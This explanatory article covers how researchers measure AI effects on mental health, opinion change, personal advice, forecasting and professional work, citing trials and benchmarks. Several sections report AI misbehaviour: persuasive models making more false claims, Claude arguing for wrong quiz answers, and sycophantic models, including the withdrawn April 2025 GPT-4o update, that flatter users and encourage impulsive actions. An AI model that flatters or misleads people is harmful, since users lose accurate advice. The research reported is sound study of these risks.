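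Depression scores fell by 2.67 points more with ChatMind than in the control group, and by 2.47 points more with ChatGPT. Both differences are statistically significant but smaller than the roughly 3.3 points that researchers generally consider meaningful to patients. There were no significant effects on a second depression scale, on anxiety (measured with the GAD-7) or on well-being. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms, so expectations may have contributed. Only 92 of the 147 participants completed the final survey. The ChatGPT result came from an exploratory analysis that Kuta and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests.

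The trial used GPT-4o and, like the Therabot trial, tested whether a chatbot helps at all, so it doesn't show whether newer ones help more. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a better design for that question. In 2023, 160 people used one of two versions of Woebot, a self-help chatbot, without knowing which they had. One version followed fixed rules and the other included generative AI, but they were otherwise the same. This trial lasted only two weeks and focused on safety and users' experience, so it did not test for lasting recovery.

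A similar trial could compare two generations of ChatGPT, but it would have to be large. The results in Kuta and colleagues' trial imply that PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. If the newer model lowered scores by one point more than the older one, detecting the difference with 80 percent power would take about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (1 / 5.7)² ≈ 510

people in each group. If as many dropped out as in that trial, the researchers would need to recruit about 1,600 people in total.

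## Measuring persuasion by changed opinions

Researchers can measure persuasion much more quickly than a patient's recovery, because a ten-minute conversation can change an opinion. They can also record the change without judging the argument.

### The standard experiment

Researchers randomly assign participants to groups. One group talks with a model that argues for a statement, such as "Britain should build more nuclear power stations". Another may read a text by a human writer or talk with a human persuader, and a control group chats with a model about something unrelated. Everyone rates their agreement with the statement before and after, and some researchers ask again weeks later. Here are invented average ratings, out of 100, from such an experiment.

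| Group | Before | After | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks with AI | 45 | 57 | 51 |
| Reads a human-written text | 45 | 52 | 49 |
| Unrelated conversation | 45 | 47 | 47 |

The control group's rating rose by 2 points without any persuasion, so the AI's effect is

(57 − 45) − (47 − 45) = 10 percentage points

The human-written text has an effect of 5 points. A month later the AI group is 4 points above the control group, so 40 percent of the AI text's initial 10-point effect remains.

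An effect of 10 points on a 100-point agreement scale is an average, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. Everyone may have moved by 10 points, or one person in ten may have gone from complete disagreement to complete agreement. Some researchers instead report the change in the share of people who support a policy. Those figures aren't comparable with averages, because a 10-point change in the share means one extra supporter in every ten people.

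### Scale, training, prompts and personal information

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. In each conversation, a model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions to estimate how much each affected persuasion.

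| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning open models on persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
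| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |

The reward model had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change an opinion most. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model chose one. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o's.

The prompt that asked for facts and evidence was more persuasive than seven others, including a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Personal information about participants, such as their age, politics and reasons for their opinion, increased persuasion much less than many people had feared.

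### Whether newer models are more persuasive

The gain from computing power suggests that persuasion rises slowly with general capability, since each further 1.59 points requires ten times as much computing power. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* reached a similar conclusion about short written messages. Among commercial models, differences in training can outweigh size. The newer GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, both of which are probably much larger.

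*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment on nine controversial topics that found a strong correlation between general capability and persuasion. More capable models tended to persuade better, but the correlation doesn't measure how much better, so progress could still be slow.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) conclude that recent gains in capability have made models substantially more persuasive. They tested four models in August 2025 and four in November, with 19,145 participants in all. The raw results from the two rounds aren't comparable, because in November the models argued only with people who disagreed with them. But Grok 4 was tested both times, so we can compare the other models' leads over it. The table shows each lead as the difference, in percentage points,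 between the shares of people who ended up on the model's side and on Grok 4's.

| Company | August model | Lead over Grok 4 | November model | Lead over Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | −0.4 | GPT-5 | 3.8 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.8 | Gemini 3 | 2.9 |

The average lead grew from 1.6 to 4.5 points. This is only weak evidence of progress, because the margin of error on the increase is about as large as the increase, and because Gemini 2.5 Flash is a smaller, cheaper kind of model than Gemini 3.

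The prompt made a bigger difference. In November GPT-5 beat Grok 4 by 10 points when both were simply told to persuade, but lost by about 3 points when both were given the facts-and-evidence prompt from the 2025 experiments. That prompt had worked best for older models. Researchers who keep using it could miss an improvement in newer models, much as a persona chosen for GPT-4.5 may have held back GPT-5 in the Turing test.

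### Comparisons with people

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier experiments and found no significant average difference in persuasiveness between models and people. Results varied widely between experiments, largely because of differences in context.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), people debated either a person or GPT-4, and some opponents received personal information about the people they debated. GPT-4 with that information had 81 percent higher odds of increasing agreement than a human opponent without it. Odds of 1.81 to 1 correspond to winning 64.4 percent of comparisons that weren't ties, which is not the share of people GPT-4 persuaded. Without the information, GPT-4's advantage was not significant.

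The original article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal information than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that claim after finding a calculation error. The corrected difference is not significant (p = 0.07). With 900 participants spread over 12 conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, such as the 0.43-point one in the much larger study.

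*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with the best-prepared human opponents so far. They included world debating champions, who helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group changed opinions compared with a control conversation.

| Persuader | Effect (points) |
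|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, they made 54 percent more factual claims per conversation, but the gain in persuasion was not statistically significant.

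The AI's replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to a similar length and pace, it lost its advantage and tied with the coached debaters. Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. A model could therefore score higher on this test by writing more, without making better arguments. The rules may also have put the debaters at a disadvantage, since they couldn't paste in prepared text.

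### How long the effect lasts

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to refute that evidence in three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers contacted the first group again after ten days and two months and found that the effect had not faded significantly. Even if everyone who didn't reply had returned to their original belief, the drop would have been 12.7 points.

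*Science* later issued a warning about the study it had published. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows in the public data. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data on 2,044 people and again reported a drop of about 20 percent that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

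Changes in political opinion fade faster. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4. This may be because people can hear new arguments about taxes or immigration every week but seldom hear anyone discuss their own evidence for a conspiracy theory.

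This fading makes lasting progress hard to detect. Suppose a new model beats an old one by 2 points immediately after the conversation, and 14 percent of each model's effect lasts, as in that contest. The lead would shrink to 0.28 points, and detecting it would take about 50 times as many people as detecting the original lead.

### Participants and topics

Researchers pay participants to take part, whereas a voter at home can end the conversation at any time. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their participants could have stopped after two exchanges but averaged seven, which suggests real interest. They still doubt that many people would choose such demanding political conversations outside a survey. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that most earlier work covers public policy and uses British or American participants.

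Participants may also report the opinion they think the researchers want. A control group that chats about an unrelated topic doesn't solve this problem, because its members have no reason to guess which way their ratings should move. The small effect that remained after several months is some evidence against this explanation, since few people would keep giving an answer just to please the researchers for so long.

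How far opinions move also depends on the topic. Someone who already agrees at 90 out of 100 can move up by only 10 points, so for part of their study Hackenburg and colleagues chose issues with moderate initial support. Opinions can also be hard to move because people hold them firmly. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. So a model that moves opinions on housing policy by 10 points isn't necessarily more persuasive than that chatbot.

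### Changed answers and changed behaviour

A person may agree with a campaign and still do nothing for it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore invited people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. Talking with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

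The models and prompts that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Fifteen combinations are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but in the second experiment, the facts-and-evidence prompt was the best of eight at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures.

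One explanation is that the two measures depend on different people. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. A model that got better at prompting supporters to act would show little progress on a test of opinions.

The AI did raise more in donations than the canvassers. Participants in the 2026 contest could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. Neither effect was detectable when the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later.

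### Persuasive arguments and sound ones

A false argument can score as well as a true one on all these measures. In the 2025 experiments, 81 percent of the models' 466,769 factual claims were accurate, but the more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, 62 percent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared to 78 percent with other prompts. The falsehoods were probably a side effect of making more claims, since telling a Llama model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

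Participants were poor at noticing the errors. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured the harm persuasion can do by using questions with right answers. People took a ten-question quiz, with a bonus for accuracy, while a partner argued for either the right or the wrong answer to each question. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who was offered a bonus for persuading them. Quiz takers chose their partner's answer 67.5 percent of the time when the partner was Claude and 59.9 percent of the time when it was a person.

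| Partner | Accuracy when partner argued for the right answer | Accuracy when partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 percent right, so Claude's greater persuasiveness made its help more valuable and its deception more harmful. Its advantage over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly one point per question as people became less willing to follow its wrong answers. A single-question test would have missed this decline. Political opinions have no answer key, but researchers can still check a model's factual claims and report their accuracy alongside the change in opinion.

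## Measuring whether personal advice helps

Studies of personal advice measure whether people like the advice, whether they follow it and whether it leaves them better off. These outcomes are easy to confuse, and each needs its own measurement and comparison. For example, a chatbot may persuade someone to leave their job, but that is good only if the decision turns out well for them.

| Question | What researchers record | What they compare it with |
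|---|---|---|
| Do people like the advice? | Ratings or choices straight after reading it | Advice from another source, with the sources hidden |
| Do people follow it? | What they do in the following weeks | What similar people do without the advice |
| Are people better off? | Well-being, income or relationships months later | How similar people fare without the advice |

### Whether people like the advice

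Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' moral dilemmas in The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. Danica Dillion and colleagues had 900 people rate advice from Appiah and from GPT-4o. According to Scientific American, the raters found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The Decoder reports that the experiment used 50 dilemmas and found no significant difference in how nuanced the advice seemed.

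These raters were members of the public, who may miss flaws that a specialist would notice. GPT-4o may also have seen some of the columns in training. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) addressed both problems in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They gave GPT-4 dilemmas that the column published after the model's release, and their raters included scholars, clergy and business students. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that differences in style would not decide the result.

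In blind comparisons, the public chose GPT-4's advice 59.6 percent of the time, the experts 55.5 percent and the students 51.3 percent. Only the public's preference was statistically significant. Just 11 experts made these choices, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

Preferences also depended on what people knew when they chose. In a second experiment, people who had seen only the dilemmas chose a human adviser 73 percent of the time. The figure was 53 percent among people who read both pieces of advice with the sources labelled, and 46 percent among those who read them without labels. Surveys of whether people want moral advice from AI are therefore a poor guide to what they think of the advice itself.

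In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023), 404 people rated ChatGPT's answers as more balanced, complete and empathetic than columnists' answers. Since AI advice was already rated above columnists' advice in 2023, a newer model that achieves the same result has not necessarily improved.

### Whether people follow it

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a randomised trial to measure both whether people follow a chatbot's advice and whether they benefit from it. In the trial, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed a hobby. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who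 had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, as did 59.5 percent of the hobby group. The second figure suggests that people readily follow chatbot advice even in casual conversation.

People were not much more cautious when more was at stake. They reported following more than 60 percent of the advice that an automated grader classed as high-stakes. But some may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

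The reports also can't show that the advice changed what people did. Someone who already planned to talk to their manager will truthfully say they followed advice to do so. The hobby group doesn't solve this problem, because its members weren't facing the same decisions.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and a comparison group received no advice. People found ChatGPT's advice much more convincing than the human advice, by 0.91 standard deviations. Yet average donations were £25.80 with ChatGPT, £28.30 with a human adviser and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment could have missed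 an effect of a few pounds, but the large difference in how convincing people found the advice didn't produce a similarly large difference in donations.

One reason may be that both kinds of adviser recommended similar amounts, averaging about £36. ChatGPT seems to have adapted to the people it was advising. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. Asking a model what it would do may therefore be a poor way to predict its advice.

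### Whether people are better off

Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, sleep, anxiety, depression and other aspects of well-being into one score. Immediately after the chat, people who had discussed a personal problem scored lower than the hobby group. Two to three weeks later, the groups did not detectably differ.

People who followed the advice reported larger improvements than those who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, so the larger improvements don't show that following the advice helped.

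The trial is good evidence against a large average effect on well-being, but some of the advice may still have been useful. Advice that helps someone choose a training course may not affect their sleep or mood within three weeks. The trial also used only one model, a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, so it can't show whether newer models give better advice.

### How flattery raises ratings

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. It makes ratings misleading, because people may give higher ratings to advice that helps them less.

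Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. The table shows how the endorsing model's users differed from the other group on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Effect of the flattering model |
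|---|---|
| Quality of the responses | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the model again | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −0.49 |

In the other two experiments, people imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict. Flattery reduced their willingness to make amends even more, by 1.45 and 1.03 points. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50 percent of those who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the rest.

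Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral model, so the differences could come from criticism as well as flattery. They also measured what participants intended to do, not whether the participants later apologised. In the real conflicts, some participants may have been right not to apologise.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people, who either discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o or had no chatbot. People who used the flattering version found the conversations more helpful than those who used the neutral version, and had stronger intentions to follow the advice. Their well-being was no better, and they were less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). The difference in social satisfaction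 is small and comes from an exploratory measure, so the finding needs to be replicated.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6 percent preferred to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice. A ranking based on users' votes could therefore reward flattery even when voters don't think it improves the advice.

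### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI relied on users' approval when it released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, and it released the update because users had responded well.

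OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. Over the next two days it became clear that the model was flattering people, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. On 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update combined several changes, so the thumbs-up data may not have been the main cause. But users' approval failed as a test, since it favoured a model that OpenAI withdrew within days, and a few testers' impressions gave a better warning than the approval numbers did.

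Claude's users also sometimes approve of conversations that may be bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that conversations flagged as having moderate or severe potential to disempower users received a thumbs-up more often than average. The flags indicate risk but don't show that these users were harmed.

### Sycophancy in newer models

Recent figures for sycophancy vary widely, partly because researchers define it differently. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes separate tests for whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, repeats a user's opinions or protects a user's self-image, and only the first test requires questions that have a correct answer.

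Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do. An automated grader checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged and gave only deserved praise. The grader found sycophancy in 9 percent of the conversations overall, 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality.

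In Maier and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, ChatGPT-5.5 affirmed what the person was doing in 87 percent of conversations. That figure includes implicit approval, and approving of someone's plan to give £30 to charity isn't bad advice, so the result doesn't mean that ChatGPT is almost ten times as sycophantic as Claude. A more informative comparison is with the human advisers in the same experiment, who affirmed the person's actions in 47 percent of conversations.

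The choice of human comparison matters too. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models sided with the person asking in 51 percent of conflicts where Reddit users had blamed that person. Maier and colleagues object that Reddit users tend to be argumentative, so they may be harsher than most advisers. Cheng and colleagues report that their finding also held with other human comparisons, including judgments by paid online workers.

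Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships. The test continued real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, so the selection may favour the newer model, as with HealthBench Hard. If newer models do flatter less, users may rate them lower even as their advice improves.

### A test for advice about leaving a job

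Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model gives people better advice about leaving a job than its old one. Researchers could recruit people who are considering leaving a job and randomly assign them to the new model, the old model or no adviser. Those without an adviser would spend the same amount of time writing about the decision. Comparing them with the other groups would show whether advice helps at all, and comparing the two models would measure progress.

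Before the conversation, everyone would rate their life satisfaction, list the options they are considering and estimate how likely they are to leave within three months. Immediately afterwards, they would list their options again, give a new estimate and say what they plan to do next. Those who had used a model would also rate its advice without knowing which model it was.

Three months later, the researchers would ask whether each person had left, what other steps they had taken, what they were earning, how satisfied they were and whether they would make the same decision again. These are invented results.

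| | New model | Old model | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of the advice, out of 7 | 6.0 | 5.2 | not asked |
| Left the job within three months | 35% | 25% | 24% |
| Life satisfaction, out of 100 | 58 | 58 | 57 |
| Would make the same decision again | 70% | 78% | 77% |

The new model is more popular and appears to have changed more decisions, but its users are no more satisfied and more of them have regrets. A developer who looked only at the ratings would conclude the advice had improved.

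The researchers should compare everyone in each group, including people who ignored the advice, because those who follow advice may differ from those who don't. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 20 points, they would need about 390 people in each group to detect a four-point difference with 80 percent power. Three months may be too soon to judge, since someone who left to retrain may not have finished the course. A second survey after a year would be useful.

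### When advice has no correct answer

Researchers can check parts of the advice an AI gives about leaving a job, even if they can't say which choice is correct because two people in the same position could reasonably choose differently.

Advice often depends on predictions. If a model gives each of 100 people a 70 percent chance of finding a new job within three months, about 70 of them should find one. A model whose probabilities match results is well calibrated. But it could achieve this by giving everyone the average chance, which would do little to help any one person decide. And people who hear that their chances are poor may never look for a job, so nobody finds out whether the prediction was right.

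Specialists can check facts, such as how much notice someone must give before resigning or whether they can claim unemployment benefit afterwards. Advice can still be bad when its facts are right, so careers advisers could also list sensible options, such as asking for different duties or finding a new job before resigning, and see which ones the model missed. Scoring answers against a list would favour long ones that mention everything, and the advisers might disagree about what belongs on it. When Luettgau and colleagues had professionals rate how harmful pieces of advice were, agreement was low, with kappas from 0.11 to 0.35.

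Researchers can also test for sycophancy by giving a model the same facts twice, once from someone who leans towards leaving and once from someone who leans towards staying. The advice can reasonably differ somewhat, since what people want is relevant to the decision. But a model that always recommends what the person already favours adds little judgment of its own. A model could pass this test by giving the same bad advice both times, so passing wouldn't prove that the advice is good.

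Later regret reflects the person's own view of the decision, but people may regret a good decision that turned out badly, for example because the new employer went bankrupt. In large, randomly assigned groups, such luck should roughly even out. People may also convince themselves that they chose well, perhaps more after resigning than after staying, because resigning is harder to undo. A model that persuades more people to resign could then appear to cause less regret without giving better advice.

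## Testing strategy and professional judgment

A manager who chooses which market to enter may not learn for years whether the choice was good. A lawyer can judge a colleague's brief straight away, but most clients can't. Researchers have tested strategic and professional judgment in four ways, each of which substitutes something easier to score.

| Test | What stands in for judgment | Time needed for a score | What it leaves out |
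|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Accuracy of stated probabilities | Until the outcome is known, often weeks or months | Choosing the question and deciding what to do |
| Business trial | Revenue and profits | Months | Why the advice helped or failed |
| Blind comparison of documents | Preferences of experts in the same occupation | Over an hour per comparison | Deciding what work is needed, and what the document achieves |
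| Expert review of research | Grades from researchers who studied the same question | About a week for the AI's work, then days of review | Choosing the question, and whether the findings prove useful |

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting tests ask for the probability of a future event and compare it with what happens. The usual measure is the Brier score. For one question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For several questions it is the average, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, gives the formula:

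Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ(*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Here *n* is the number of questions, *p*ᵢ is the forecast for question *i* and *o*ᵢ is the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

Suppose two analysts estimate the chance that a central bank will cut interest rates in March and the chance that an airline will go bankrupt this year. The bank cuts rates and the airline survives.

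| Analyst | Rate cut (happened) | Bankruptcy (didn't happen) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80% | 30% | (0.20² + 0.30²) / 2 = 0.065 |
| Bold | 95% | 60% | (0.05² + 0.60²) / 2 ≈ 0.181 |

The bold analyst did slightly better on the rate cut but far worse on the airline, because squaring gives large errors much more weight. Answering 50 percent every time would score 0.25. *ForecastBench* (2024) explains that the score also favors forecasters who report the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 70 percent chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and a worse 0.25 by exaggerating to 90 percent.

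### Models and superforecasters

ForecastBench is a continuing contest between AI systems and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. About half its questions, such as whether a share price will rise, come from databases. The rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and often concern one-off events.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in October 2025 the best model in the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasting contest, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower is better. Someone who always gave the eventual outcome a 68 percent chance would match GPT-4.5's score, and someone who always gave it a 72 percent chance would match the superforecasters' score. The institute estimated that models were improving by about 0.016 points a year and would catch up in late 2026. Its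 later post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, found a similar improvement of 0.015 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a model tested a year later.

By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models, so some of the improvement may come from the software built around the models.

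It is more certain that the models have improved than that they match superforecasters. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty between the old and new questions, and it warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024, although teams usually do better. The company has an interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable. The contest partly allows for it by using the median of the superforecasters' predictions, which cancels out some individual errors.

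Another problem is that forecasters see the current market price when they answer market questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the contest's 527 forecasters scored worse than they would have by copying the price, and that none, human or AI, reliably beat the price. These questions may therefore reward trust in the market more than independent judgment.

As of May 2026, human experts still outperformed AI models on Metaculus, a forecasting site whose staff write the questions by hand. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a team of professional forecasters outscored a team of the best bots in all four quarterly contests between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The best single model later trailed the professionals by about 16 points on the site's scale, which is roughly how much models improved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1. A straight-line projection suggests models will catch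 up around June 2027. Models are getting steadily better at forecasting, but whether they have caught up with the best people depends on the questions.

New systems appear in ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after they submit forecasts. Researchers can get a score immediately by asking about past events, but the answers may be in the model's training data or turn up in a search. Both kinds of test supply the question, whereas a strategist has to realise that a supplier's finances matter before asking how likely the supplier is to fail, and then decide what to do about it.

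### Business results

A business trial measures what happens after people receive advice. In a five-month field experiment, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a business assistant built on GPT-4. The published version of their paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenue or profits.

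The average combined opposite effects. The assistant made entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly perform nearly 10 percent worse, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent. If the two groups were the same size, the average would be a gain of only about 2.5 percent. The tendency of struggling businesses to recover and successful ones to slip back can't explain the difference, because it would also occur without the assistant.

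Both groups seem to have asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose to follow different parts of it. An expert who graded only the assistant's replies could have missed both the harm and the benefit. Profits reflect these effects but don't show whether a particular piece of advice was sound.

The trial tested one model, so it can't show progress. A comparison of two models would have to be very large. The reported effects imply that a 25 percent difference in business performance is roughly 0.2 standard deviations. If a newer assistant improved performance by 5 percent more than an older one, or about 0.04 standard deviations, detecting the difference with 80 percent power would take about

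2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.04² = 9,800

businesses in each group. Measuring each business several times would reduce that number, but the trial would still take months, and developers might have replaced both models by the end.

### Blind comparison of professional documents

OpenAI's GDPval test is faster because it evaluates the work itself. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to create 1,320 tasks from their own work in 44 occupations. Each task includes a request, often with supporting files, and a professional's finished work, such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

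Experts from the same occupation then compare the model's work with the professional's, with the labels removed. For the main results, each model attempted 220 tasks three times and three experts judged each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour, so judging one model took the equivalent of about a year of full-time work for one person. The experts agreed with one another 71 percent of the time.

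The table combines those results with later ones from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Patwardhan and colleagues define a win as work rated better than the professional's, while the later figures also count ties, so the two columns aren't directly comparable.

| Model | Wins | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | – |
| o3 | 35.2% | – |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | – |
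| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | – | 70.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 84.9% |

The best rate of wins or ties rose from 47.6 percent in the 2025 paper to 84.9 percent in April 2026. That is rapid progress on work without an answer key, even allowing for OpenAI's interest in good results for its own models. The 1.9-point gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is much weaker evidence of progress, because a gap that small could be due to chance even with 1,980 independent comparisons of each model.

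A model that already matches or beats professionals in 85 percent of comparisons has limited room to improve on this measure. Newer results come from GDPval-AA, a version by the testing company Artificial Analysis that gives models chess-style ratings. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,748 and GPT-5.5 at 1,494. On the usual scale, the newer model, with less than three months of further development, would be expected to win about 81 percent of comparisons between them. In September, the results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* did not include GDPval at all.

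Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra rated about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on GDPval-AA. At that gap, Astra would be expected to win 44 percent of comparisons between them. But it gained about 90 points on AA-Briefcase, which tests projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. On those projects its analysis improved but its presentation got worse. A test of single documents, such as GDPval-AA, can therefore miss progress on longer work.

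### Whether a good document does its job

Presentation also mattered in the original test. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was especially good at formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was especially good at following instructions and calculating correctly. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work, mostly for formatting faults, raised its win rate by 5 points. Clear formatting is useful to a client, but it is a small part of a consultant's or lawyer's judgment.

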